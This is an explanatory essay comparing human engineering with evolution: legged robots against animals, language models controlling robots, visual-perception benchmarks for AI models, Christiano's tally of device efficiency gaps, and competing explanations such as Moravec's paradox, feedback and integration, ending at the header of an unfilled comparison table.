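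On even ground, the fastest legged robots of 2024 were nearly as fast as animals their own size. Animals were still faster at every size, and their lead grew on rough or soft ground. Some robots jumped very high by storing energy in springs, as many animals do, but animals of similar mass jumped higher. Few robots could turn quickly.

Robustness is the hardest of the three to measure, so Burden and colleagues mostly gave examples. A horse keeps running while its body grows 20-fold from foal to adult. A rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its weight without tiring. Many lizards and insects shed a tail or a leg to distract a predator and can still run away without it. Animals also cross obstacles taller than themselves. In contrast, a robot's performance fell steeply under a heavy load or with a damaged leg.

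Animals therefore outperformed robots in range, agility and robustness. Robots had less range largely because they could carry only so much energy, which a support crew can replace. In agility and robustness, they lacked the ability itself, since no robot at any price could have followed a goat up a mountain.

### The parts of a runner

Burden and colleagues next divided each runner into a power supply, a frame, actuators (muscles or motors), sensors and a control system. The figures below come from *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, 2024).

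| Measure | Animals | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Stored energy (kWh/kg) | 6.7 (fat) | 2.7 (gasoline), 0.2 (battery) |
| Sustained power supply (kW/kg) | 1.2 | 0.2 (gasoline engine), 10.9 (battery) |
| Stiffness for density (MPa·m³/kg) | under 10 (bone, insect cuticle) | 71 (carbon fiber) |
| Strength for density (kPa·m³/kg) | under 90 (bone, insect cuticle) | 516 (carbon fiber) |
| Peak torque (N·m/kg) | 6–133 (muscle) | 14–164 (electric motor) |
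| Mechanical power (W/kg) | 50–350 (muscle) | 1,000–10,000 (electric motor) |
| Smallest detectable strain | 10⁻⁵–10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹–10⁻⁸ |
| Light sensors | 10⁸ (human eye) | 10⁸ (phone camera) |
| Neurons | 10⁶–8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁴–10⁶ (brain-like chips) |

Fat stores far more energy per kilogram than robot batteries do. A kilogram of pure fat contains 39.5 megajoules, but only 87% of fat tissue is fuel, and cells turn that fuel into ATP, their energy carrier, with about 70% efficiency. A kilogram of fat tissue therefore provides about 24 megajoules, or 6.7 kilowatt-hours, of usable energy. A good robot battery holds 0.217 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so fat provides about 31 times as much. In the main paper, Burden and colleagues put the factor at 50.

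Animals lose part of this lead when they turn the energy into movement. Electric motors can convert more than 90% of the energy they receive, while muscle in most animals converts about 30%. If the 30% applies to the energy in ATP, a kilogram of fat yields about 2 kilowatt-hours of mechanical work, ten times the 0.2 or so from a kilogram of battery. The 2.7 kilowatt-hours for gasoline is already mechanical output, so an engine would be slightly ahead of fat.

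Batteries also release energy about nine times as fast as an animal's cells do, per unit of weight. Gasoline's biggest advantage is refueling speed. A gas pump delivers as much energy as a person needs for a day in a fraction of a second. Human digestion limits someone who runs every day for 100 days to about 40 km a day.

As a frame material, carbon fiber is, for its density, about seven times as stiff as bone and six times as strong. Those figures don't account for bone's fine inner structure, which stops cracks from spreading, or its ability to heal.

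The range given for electric motors combines different machines. Motors that drive a joint directly have the highest power but low torque, and gears raise the torque but reduce power and add weight. A fairer test is whether a single motor can match muscle on both measures. A geared motor that MIT engineers built for an artificial ankle reaches 164 newton-metres and 329 watts per kilogram, excluding the structure of the ankle itself. That is more torque than any muscle on Burden's list produces, and more power than any except quail flight muscle.

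Muscle still has an advantage at insect scale, where electric motors work poorly. The piezoelectric strips that drive one small walking robot reach 11 newton-metres per kilogram, near the bottom of the 10 to 60 range for a cockroach's hind leg. But the strips produce about three times as much power as the cockroach's muscle.

Engineered strain sensors can detect deformations thousands of times smaller than any animal can, but robots carry few of them. Burden counts fewer than 100 joint sensors in a typical robot. An insect has thousands of strain sensors in its shell, and a person has about 20,000 touch receptors and 5,000 muscle stretch receptors. The main paper's figures for both types of human receptor are ten times higher. By either count, a person can lose many sensors and still walk, while a robot may need all of its sensors.

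Robots have much faster wiring than animals. A nerve signal takes about 8 milliseconds to travel down a one-metre leg, while a fast computer cable can carry a signal the same distance in 1.3 microseconds. Animals cannot match this speed because faster nerves have to be thicker, and nerves that fast would not fit inside the leg.

Burden and colleagues found that brains have more neurons than chips do, but they made the questionable choice to consider only chips that imitate the way neurons fire. The largest of these had a million artificial neurons. Burden concedes that ordinary processors might control a robot as well as a nervous system does. Nobody knows how large a brain running requires, and some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons.

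### Good parts and poor wholes

Animals store more energy than robots and have more touch sensors and larger brains, but Burden and colleagues thought these advantages explained only a small part of the gap between them. They imagined a cyborg that combined the best parts of animals and robots: fat for fuel, a carbon-fiber skeleton, muscles, electronic wiring and an enormous artificial brain. They then imagined an even easier case, a simulated runner whose frame never breaks, whose joints produce any torque on demand and whose controller has perfect information and nearly unlimited computation. They suspected that even this runner would be less agile and robust than a real animal.

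They concluded by elimination that the trouble lies in integration, meaning that engineers do not know how to combine good parts into a good runner. They named four obstacles:

- Engineers have few ways to measure agility or robustness, so they can't improve either one systematically.
- An improvement in one part can make another worse. Gears that give a leg more torque also make it heavier and less able to yield when the foot hits the ground.
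- Parts can behave in new ways once they are connected, and engineers find out only by connecting them.
- There are far too many combinations to try. Ten options for each of 20 parts would already give 10²⁰ designs.

Natural selection is well suited to this kind of problem because it acts only on whole animals. There have also been far more trials in evolution than in robotics. Burden and colleagues estimated that there have been 1,000 to 10 million times as many generations of animals as of robots, and perhaps a quintillion (10¹⁸) times as many insects as robots. Given that head start, they thought robots were improving remarkably fast.

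An argument by elimination depends on having considered all the alternatives, and nobody ran the simulation with the ideal runner. The comparison of parts was also informal. Burden and colleagues wrote that they found no principled way to weight such different animals and machines, which a true meta-analysis would need in order to combine many measurements into one average, so they picked representative examples. They also left out any technology that no autonomous runner uses, such as spider silk and nuclear reactors. Other examples might have reversed some of the close results, such as the one for torque, but probably not those with differences of several orders of magnitude.

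They suggested that engineers make better use of existing parts by first perfecting small groups of them, such as a joint that combines a motor, a spring, a sensor and a simple controller, and then building robots from these groups.

### Races and matches since 2024

Robots have done much better against people since that review. In April 2025, the humanoid robot Tiangong Ultra won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 2 hours and 40 minutes, well over twice the time of a good human runner, and its crew had to change its batteries during the race. A year later, a humanoid from the phone maker Honor ran the Beijing race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than any person has ever run a half-marathon.

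Engineers took 53 years to match people at running 21 km on a road, counting from WABOT-1, a walking humanoid that Waseda University in Tokyo built in 1973. Evolution has produced better runners than people, though. A pronghorn, an American antelope, can keep up about 65 km/h for 11 km, while Honor's robot averaged 25 km/h. The robot also ran on a paved course, so its time is little evidence of robustness.

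In drone racing, people and computers fly similar machines, so differences between their bodies don't affect the comparison. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions in Abu Dhabi, at speeds of up to 96 km/h. It had a single camera and did all its computing on board. The win shows that a machine can see and react well enough to outrace the best human pilots on a marked course. But people did not evolve to steer drones, so a falcon would be a better comparison.

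Table tennis requires a machine to follow a small, spinning ball and move an arm to meet it. In 2024, a robot from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against people and lost to every advanced player. In April 2026, Sony described a stronger robot, Ace, which won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, though Sony reported that it later beat professionals. Ace tracked the ball with cameras placed around the table, whereas its opponents could see it only from where they stood.

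Each of these machines does one thing under conditions its builders knew in advance. In those contests, machines no longer lag in ability. But a table tennis player can also run for a bus and carry shopping home, and no single robot had matched people across such a range of activities.

### Hands

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, argued in a 2025 essay that hands would be especially difficult because dexterity depends on touch. He described an experiment in which a person lights a match easily, then fumbles after an anaesthetic numbs the fingertips. Some companies were training humanoid robots on videos of people at work, but Brooks did not expect robots to learn dexterity this way because the videos don't record what the people felt. The large difference in touch sensors between animals and robots supports his concern.

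Much of the progress since then has come from models originally built for language. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to RT-2, a Google model from July 2023. Google trained a language model that could also interpret images to produce a robot's movements directly. By the autumn of 2026, general-purpose models could control robots too. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee who gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth version was very good.

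Painting can be a forgiving task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a systematic test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then tried each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

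The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, against 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. It never failed at playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. In every navigation test, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. The models did much worse at household chores. In 90 attempts, they put a combined total of only five dishes in the dishwasher rack. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

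This resembles Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as chess, proved easier to automate than seeing and moving. The same robot could do sums on an abacus but could not load a washing machine. Handling dishes and limp cloth takes careful contact, as Brooks would expect, but a simulation can't show whether better touch would have solved the problem. For laundry, at least, the models lagged in ability, because none succeeded even once.

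Such results may soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five robotics benchmarks that the best control program completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the following three months. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in that year, but in the next three months the leading program's odds on them, measured against an older system, rose 21-fold. Language models took the first two places, ahead of every program designed specifically for robots. Playground also found that robots were still slow and that most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

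Programs designed for robots still had an advantage in complex handling. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, covers RoboColiseum, a simulated contest between four language models and a specialized program. The language models were better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to the specialized program at jobs such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the pot by the handles, it lifted the pot easily.

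The same tests give some support to the claim that integration matters. The testers removed parts of the control system one at a time and left the language model unchanged. Removing information about how far each movement had missed its target lowered the success rate at following instructions from 90% to 80% and raised the average time from 33 minutes to 58. Without a record of its earlier actions, a model succeeded at putting blocks in a box in two of four layouts, while the full system had succeeded in all four. In both failures, the model picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement.

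In factories, where engineers control the surroundings, reliability is often the larger problem. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model that turns images and instructions into movements. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of failure, the robot has a 44% chance of completing 20 attempts in a row. A factory would need someone nearby to deal with the failures, which would reduce the savings.

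Some systems can do a job but cost too much to run. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to steer a two-armed robot in an object-selection test. It succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Each attempt cost about $5, and Toropov had to adjust the setup to allow for the model's delays. A person paid $20 an hour who needed ten seconds would cost about 6 cents. The model had largely overcome the lag in ability in that test, but cost roughly 90 times as much as a person.

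### Cameras and eyes

Seeing requires a sensor that turns light into signals and a system that works out what the signals represent. Engineers matched animals in these two parts of vision at very different times.

Cameras match eyes on most measures of sensing. A human eye has about 100 million light receptors, and the best phone cameras have as many pixels. Eyes and the most sensitive electronic detectors can both respond to a single photon. Cameras are far ahead in absolute performance, since they can photograph distant galaxies or form images from X-rays. A phone's camera module weighs several grams, about as much as a human eye, so Christiano's impression that human products are typically around 1,000 times heavier or more expensive than evolved ones doesn't hold for the weight of cameras.

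The eye sends much less data than a high-resolution camera. Burden cites an estimate that the optic nerve carries about 10 megabits per second. A camera recording 100 million pixels at 30 frames per second and 10 bits per pixel produces 30 gigabits per second, or 3,000 times as much. The eye needs less data partly because it sees sharply only in a small central area. The retina also starts processing the image before it sends signals to the brain, so even in the eye, sensing and interpretation are hard to separate completely.

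### The path to parity in image recognition

Interpretation took much longer. In 1966, Seymour Papert of MIT proposed that students spend a summer building a large part of a visual system. The system would divide an image into objects and background, and eventually name the objects. Researchers spent the next several decades on these problems.

Some of the ideas that eventually worked came from biology. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima described a neural network loosely modeled on the visual cortex of cats. Its early layers detected simple features such as edges, and later layers combined them into shapes. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network with a similar structure to read handwritten postal codes. It worked well on digits, but computers were too weak and image collections too small for the method to work on ordinary photographs.

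The ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010, gave researchers a common measure of image recognition. Programs learned from about 1.2 million labeled photographs and then identified the main object in new ones, choosing from 1,000 categories. They could make five guesses per picture, and a picture counted as an error if all five were wrong. In 2012, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Other researchers quickly adopted the method, and the winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014.

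The human error rate used for comparison, 5.1%, came mainly from Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford, who practiced on the categories and then labeled 1,500 pictures. Researchers at Microsoft reported a network with an error rate of 4.9% in February 2015 and one with 3.6% at the end of the year. On this measure, machines caught up with humans 49 years after Papert's project, close to the 47 years they took at chess.

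Matching human accuracy on ImageNet was a narrow achievement. The categories include more than 100 breeds of dog, which most people can't tell apart, so scores depended partly on specialized knowledge as well as sight. Researchers also found that they could make a network mislabel a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. Networks trained on clear photographs often failed on noisy or blurred ones that people could still recognize. In 2015, machines therefore matched people's accuracy on one kind of picture but were still less robust, much as robots could run on smooth ground before they could handle rough terrain.

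### The visual errors that remain

The leading AI systems of 2026 can describe a photograph, read a chart or follow a written question about a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably they do this. The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups, each with an original question and three close variants that might change the names or rearrange the objects. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The models answered every question six times without tools.

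The researchers selected questions that would be easy for people but not for machines. They kept an original question only if at least three of four people had answered it correctly and at least one of five earlier AI models had failed on it at least once in four tries. The people used only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and typically needed about a minute.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% correct on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. By this stricter measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%, and the top five models averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 percentage points behind the leader on a single try but 29 points behind on the stricter measure, because small error rates compound over 16 answers.

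Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. In 31% of wrong answers, the model misjudged a position, direction or path, and in 23% it miscounted. Of 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, often caused mistakes.

People and the models found different questions hard. Before the researchers removed the questions that too many people had missed, people were most accurate on visual questions, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic ones, at 76%. The models averaged 98% on mathematical questions and 83% on visual ones. The percentages for people and models come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories can be compared. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

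More reasoning barely improved the models' visual perception. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its score on the stricter measure fell by 42 points on mathematical questions but only 3 on visual ones. A model that has misread a picture can't correct the mistake by thinking longer about its wrong description. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) found something similar with scientific images, even though models could use tools to inspect them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored about the same. The best model answered 64% of the questions correctly on all three tries.

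Kelly and colleagues did not test people for consistency, so the exam does not show that people see more reliably than machines. Each person answered a question only once, and the average accuracy on the final set of original questions was 90.8%, lower than the best model's 97.8% on a single try. If people's errors were independent, someone with an accuracy of 90.8% would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. People who take more care would probably do better, and most of the mistakes people made on this exam may have been slips. Still, on these questions, the best models are not clearly behind an ordinary person.

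AI models lag further on harder visual questions. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions that three people had independently answered correctly, and removed those that AI models could already solve consistently. The tasks include following a line through intersections and reading unclear text. A question counted as solved if a model got it right at least once in three tries. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% overall but only 27.5% of the counting questions. It had answered 96.8% of the questions on Humanity's First Exam correctly on a single try.

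The two scores differ so much largely because the researchers chose their questions differently. Both tests favor pictures that models find difficult, so neither score indicates how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph. The tests do help distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of reliability. A model that fails three times on a question that three people answered correctly probably lacks some ability, at least for that kind of picture. Kelly and colleagues found both kinds of failure. On average across models, about half of the shortfall on their stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right.

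Some failures involve what a picture implies. In one example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), models had to say whether certain chains were bearing the weight of a plough pulled by horses. The chains are taut, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that they hung slack. All three models also said that two more books would not fit on a shelf with visible gaps. Elorian picked these examples to illustrate its test, so they do not show how common such mistakes are.

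In the RoboColiseum tests, all four language models did worse at controlling a robot when the testers added noise to its camera images or covered part of the lens. A robot that misreads an image may drop a book before anyone notices the mistake, whereas a person who asks a model about a photo of a shelf can take another picture if the answer seems wrong.

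## Surveys across domains and explanations of the unevenness

Two surveys have tried to compare human engineering with evolution across many domains. Christiano made rough estimates for seven kinds of device, and AI Impacts compiled a longer list of problems.

### Christiano's tally

Christiano estimated how far each device was behind its evolved counterpart, mostly by comparing the energy or time each needed for the same performance. The table gives the gaps in orders of magnitude. The V100 is a computer chip Nvidia introduced in 2017.

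| Human design | Evolved design | Measure | Human design is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy use | 3 behind |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy use | 1–2 behind |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Efficiency | 1 ahead |
| Solar panel | Water plant | Payback time | 4 behind |
| Plant making liquid fuel from electricity | Liver making fat | Payback time | 2 behind |
| V100 chip | Brain | Operations per joule | 1–2 behind |
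| V100 chip | Brain | Energy to make | 4 behind |
| Light sensor | Eye | Performance for its power | 3–4 behind |
| Moving machine | Animal | Energy use | 2 behind |

He concluded that human designs typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as evolved ones, and that manufacturing adds another two to four orders of magnitude. He was surprised that the gap was so small and so consistent. His estimates roughly match the ones he gave Patel in 2023.

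Some of these numbers change a lot when checked. A dialysis machine draws two or three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, an average of about 170 watts. Christiano guessed that kidneys use half a watt, because they make up about 0.5% of a body that uses 80 watts. But kidneys use nearly a tenth of a resting body's energy. If they use 6 or 7 watts, the machine draws about 25 times as much power as the kidneys, rather than about 340 times. A fair ratio would be higher than 25, because dialysis does only part of a healthy kidney's work.

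The estimates of the manufacturing gaps are weaker still. Christiano converted prices into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so ten square metres of solar panel at $2,000 became 40,000 kilowatt-hours. He gave the leaves the energy content of spinach, which is mostly water, and got a gap of six orders of magnitude. Counting the energy directly, a panel takes about 1,000 times as much to make as the same area of leaf. Christiano noticed that something was wrong, because his figures implied that a plant recaptures the energy in its leaves within about a minute, while the fastest-growing plants take around half a day to double. He also warned that using prices might overstate evolution's advantage by up to an order of magnitude.

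To apply the tally to AI, a forecaster has to assume that the gap is similar in every domain at any one time. It might be if evolution and engineers are both far from the best possible designs, because the quality of a design could then depend mostly on how much searching went into it. But engineers would then be closing the gap at about the same speed everywhere, and they are not. Christiano estimated that chips gain an order of magnitude in operations per joule every five years. By his figures, chips were four or five orders of magnitude behind the brain in 2000. On the same assumption about the brain, Nvidia's Rubin is behind by a factor of only about three. Aircraft's score for mass carried per unit of energy rose by a factor of 1.6 in the 40 years after the Mustang. Unlike chip designers, aircraft designers were close to a physical limit.

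Cotra used the tally in her 2020 report on forecasting AI. According to *Paul Christiano*, a page in an archive of the blog Astral Codex Ten, she combined it with comparisons between AI systems and animals of similar computing capacity, such as a honeybee and a program that plays the video game StarCraft. She then assumed that a human-level AI system would need ten times the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* repeats an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons had little to do with the learning algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. This is plainly true of dialysis machines. Chips did change in that time, but their energy efficiency isn't evidence of how well an algorithm learns.

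### The choice of cases and measures

The 32 problems on the AI Impacts list would make a broader sample, but the page still had no results in November 2026, almost seven years after publication. Eight of the problems concern movement or balance and six concern light or sound, so a simple count of wins would depend heavily on those two areas. The list includes recording sound, which hardly any animal does, and leaves out making ammonia, which bacteria and factories both do.

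The two projects also start from different measures. AI Impacts first asks when engineers matched the best evolved performance, and only then considers energy and mass. Christiano began with energy and mass. Even with identical cases, the AI Impacts approach would make engineers look better, because machines do best in absolute performance.

Missing cases bias Christiano's tally in both directions. He noted that for many organs, a replacement 100 times less efficient would be useless in a patient, so few people have tried to build one. A table like his may therefore omit the largest gaps in evolution's favor. But he also left out arithmetic, air freight and fertilizer, where engineers are far ahead of evolution.

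Christiano considered eyes and leaves especially fair cases because animals need to see and people need cameras, and both plants and people need energy from the sun. Even these comparisons depend on what is measured. A solar panel is more efficient than a leaf but has a longer payback time. For the eye, Christiano started from a 2003 image sensor that used ten times as much power as an eye, had a tenth of the time resolution and was 100 times less precise. Multiplying the three gives a gap of 10,000, which he reduced somewhat because an eye doesn't achieve its best figures all at once. For example, its sharpest vision covers only the center of the view.

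### Freedom from biological constraints

Because the gap varies, forecasters need to know what makes it large or small. Christiano explained most of the cases where human designs beat evolved ones by noting that engineers can do things animals can't, such as paving the ground before driving over it.

This explains many of the cases where machines outperform their biological counterparts. An ammonia factory runs at temperatures that would kill any bacterium. The GlobalFlyer could be 83% fuel because it didn't have to grow, feed or reproduce. But engineers do badly when they have to work within a body's constraints. Christiano found an artificial heart driven by a pump weighing 6 kg, about 20 times as much as a human heart.

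Legged robots fit this explanation less well. Their builders can use carbon fiber, electronic wiring and powerful motors, none of which an animal can grow, and a crew can replace the batteries. Animals still outran robots over rough ground for half a century. These freedoms help only when they let engineers remove whatever makes the task hard, and engineers can't smooth all the rough ground a robot might have to cross.

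AI research should then be a favorable case, because nearly all of it already takes place on computers. Developers can copy an artificial researcher and give it far more to read than a person could read. Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy. At 250 words per minute, a person would need more than three hours to read the same text.

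### Brute force and simple theory

Kokotajlo argued that the first aeroplane came when engines became powerful enough to lift a crude design. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a similar way, by examining far more positions than a person can. Image recognition is a third example. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, writes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that researchers had most of the ideas behind today's neural networks by the 1980s. The breakthrough around 2012 came only once they began running the networks on graphics chips.

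This explanation is easy to apply in hindsight, when everyone knows which variable mattered. Harvard's robot insects had muscles that produced more lift for their weight than real insects' muscles, but they still couldn't fly on a battery. Kokotajlo named his variables for AI in advance, in 2021, and one was the length of training, which he compared with a human lifetime. Erdil puts the brain's computation up to the age of 30 at 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4 had passed that by 2023, if Patel's figure is right. AI systems were writing most of the leading laboratories' code about three years later. That is roughly the delay Kokotajlo expected, though these systems still can't do everything a person can. If brute force is the main explanation, automated AI research will be fast for as long as laboratories can keep adding chips.

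Other engineers succeeded with less waste because they had a simple theory. According to MacKay's formula for flight, designers can improve only the engine and the shape. Chemists could calculate how much ammonia to expect at a given temperature and pressure before anyone built a factory. Such a theory shows engineers where to look and how much improvement is still possible.

But engineers can manage without such a theory. Biochemists improve enzymes by directed evolution without being able to predict which changes will help. Developers had no theory that predicted what a large neural network would be able to do. A simple theory of the parts isn't always enough either, since engineers have understood the mechanics of a rigid leg for centuries. By this explanation, AI research would be slow, because researchers mostly have to try a method to find out whether it works.

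### Feedback

Chess programmers can find out within minutes whether their program won or lost a game. The ImageNet challenge gave researchers a clear score for every network they tried, and BASF's chemists ran thousands of small tests to find a cheap catalyst for ammonia. In each case, the engineers could make many attempts and tell which ones were better.

Narayanan suggests that fast feedback on many attempts, more than any difference between types of reasoning, may explain why AI systems do so much better at chess than at law. A program can play millions of games and find out who won each one, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and immediately learn which are good.

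Christiano told Patel something similar about long jobs. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, but developers training it to do a month of work would get far fewer examples from the same amount of activity. In the worst case, Christiano thought, the cost of training would grow in proportion to the length of the task. A month has about 160 working hours, so feedback on a month's work would then cost 9,600 times as much as feedback on a minute's work. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) includes the expense of such feedback among the things forecasters can reason from, along with the brain's resources and the supply of training data.

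*NeuroAI and Beyond* reported in April 2026 that no robotic system could crack an egg, separate it and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. It attributes such failures to training AI systems on fixed collections of text, images and video. A video of a cook shows what happened when the cook moved, but not what would have happened if a robot had gripped the egg harder.

Share prices are a good counterexample. Traders get exact feedback every second at almost no cost, yet Narayanan lists predicting share prices among tasks that are hard for both people and AI. Feedback helps little when there is hardly any stable pattern to learn. Natural selection also worked with slow and unreliable feedback, since a well-designed animal may die young by accident.

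If this explanation is right, automated AI researchers would improve quickly at work that can be scored with a short experiment, such as making a program run faster. They would improve more slowly at choosing ideas whose benefits appear only in a very large training run.

### Integration

Burden and colleagues thought that robots ran less well than animals because engineers did not know how to combine good parts into a good runner. The liver may be another example of insufficient knowledge holding engineers back. Christiano wrote that biologists had not described many of its functions well enough for anyone to copy them, and that many other organs are hard to separate from the rest of the body.

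However, engineers combine huge numbers of parts in other machines. A modern chip can have 100 billion transistors, and an airliner has millions of parts. Their designers keep the connections between parts few and predictable, so that one team can change a wing flap without other teams having to redesign their parts. Integration is hard when every part affects many others. In a legged robot, for example, the weight of a leg affects the motor, the balance and the energy supply.

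Neural networks avoid some of this difficulty because training adjusts all their parameters together. That may be why language models took the lead in some robot tests so soon after developers connected them to robots. If the explanation also holds for AI research, AI systems should be good at individual steps, such as writing code or reading a graph, but much worse at completing a whole project.

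### Money and demand

Engineers improve what somebody will pay for. Hospitals buy dialysis machines to keep patients alive and have little reason to care whether the machines use 100 watts or 200. A large gap in energy use between a dialysis machine and a kidney may therefore exist only because no one tried to close it. Similarly, reversible computing has received so little money compared with conventional computing that its slow progress is weak evidence of how hard it is.

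*Continuing the takeoffs debate* applies the same idea to evolution. When a process improves something, the measure being improved tends to change smoothly, but other measures can change suddenly. Natural selection favored individuals who left descendants, whether or not their species would come to dominate the planet, so the sudden rise of humans is weak evidence about how AI will progress. Developers do aim at useful AI, which makes steady progress in usefulness more likely.

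More funding doesn't always bring faster progress, though. BASF opened its ammonia factory on a single company's budget, nine years after Haber began his work. Self-driving cars attracted huge investments, but more than 15 years passed between Waymo's first tests on public roads and the recent public debate about whether to ban the cars. Investors also put money into fields that are already moving quickly, so a field may be well funded because its problems were easy. If funding is what matters, AI research should be among the fastest cases, since few kinds of research have attracted so much.

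### Moravec's paradox

The best-known explanation of the unevenness comes from Hans Moravec, the roboticist behind Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computers could match an adult at draughts but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving, and he explained the difference by how long evolution had selected for each ability. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and the parts of the brain that control these abilities work so well that people don't notice the difficulty. He called abstract thought "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He thought people find it hard because they are bad at it, and that a machine could easily overtake them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives a recent version of this argument. It describes human intelligence as specialized for survival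 in the physical world, and says that people can't become really good at many tasks outside that range, such as chess.

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, with a measure of how hard each one is for people and for AI. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them and ignore the many that are easy for both people and AI, such as noughts and crosses, and those that are hard for both, such as reading an undeciphered script. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the two kinds of difficulty seem to be opposed.

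Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill. The programs that Moravec admired worked in small, closed worlds with complete rules, such as a table with a few blocks on it. They failed in the real world, where reasoning requires common sense. Human reasoning may depend on everything that animal brains learned to do before it. Narayanan concludes that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, which is hard to maintain after November 2026, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. His distinction between closed and open problems is easier to defend, since a mathematical proof follows fixed rules and a computer can check it.

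Outside cognition, how long evolution has selected for an ability is a poor guide to how hard it is for engineers to match. Bacteria have been making ammonia from nitrogen for well over a billion years, longer than any animal has had eyes, but engineers needed nine years to develop a way to do it. Engineers have also built aircraft, though insects have flown for more than 300 million years. Long selection may produce an excellent design without making it hard for engineers to do the same job by other means.

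Erdil thinks Moravec was partly right, but that a skill's age alone doesn't determine how hard it is to automate. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange data far faster than people can. Erdil's explanation is that an animal gains little from communicating well if the others around it communicate badly. He therefore expects a skill to be hard to automate if it is old and doing it better would have helped an animal leave more descendants. This assumes that there were still better designs to find. If evolution reached the best design early, the extra time made no difference.

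Erdil also suggests a way to estimate how much selection a skill has undergone. Selection tends to remove large differences between people, so a skill that nearly everyone has to a similar degree has probably been under selection for a long time. No one's metabolism is ten times more efficient than average, but some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others. He expects AI to take over earlier in skills where the best performers are further ahead of the average person after equal training.

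A reader replied that gymnasts and basketball players also differ enormously from ordinary people. Another reader answered that those sports are too recent to count. In an older skill such as walking or running, the ratio is only 4.5, since the best marathon runners take about two hours and an ordinary person who walks the whole way takes about nine. An ordinary chess player with 4.5 times as much thinking time would still lose to the champion. But this defense requires deciding which physical skills are old, which the measure was supposed to determine. People also differ greatly at picking shares and writing hit songs, and AI has not mastered either.

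In December 2024, Erdil used this theory to predict that AI would automate software engineering, some kinds of art, and the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, before plumbing, surgery and car repair. Two years later, progress in mathematics and software had matched his predictions, and the best models still could not put laundry into a simulated washing machine. The software prediction was not very risky, because language models could already write useful code in 2024. The results also fit the feedback explanation, since a computer can run code and check proofs more easily than it can tell whether a plumbing repair will last.

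### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | Cases that fit | Cases that do not fit | Prediction for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
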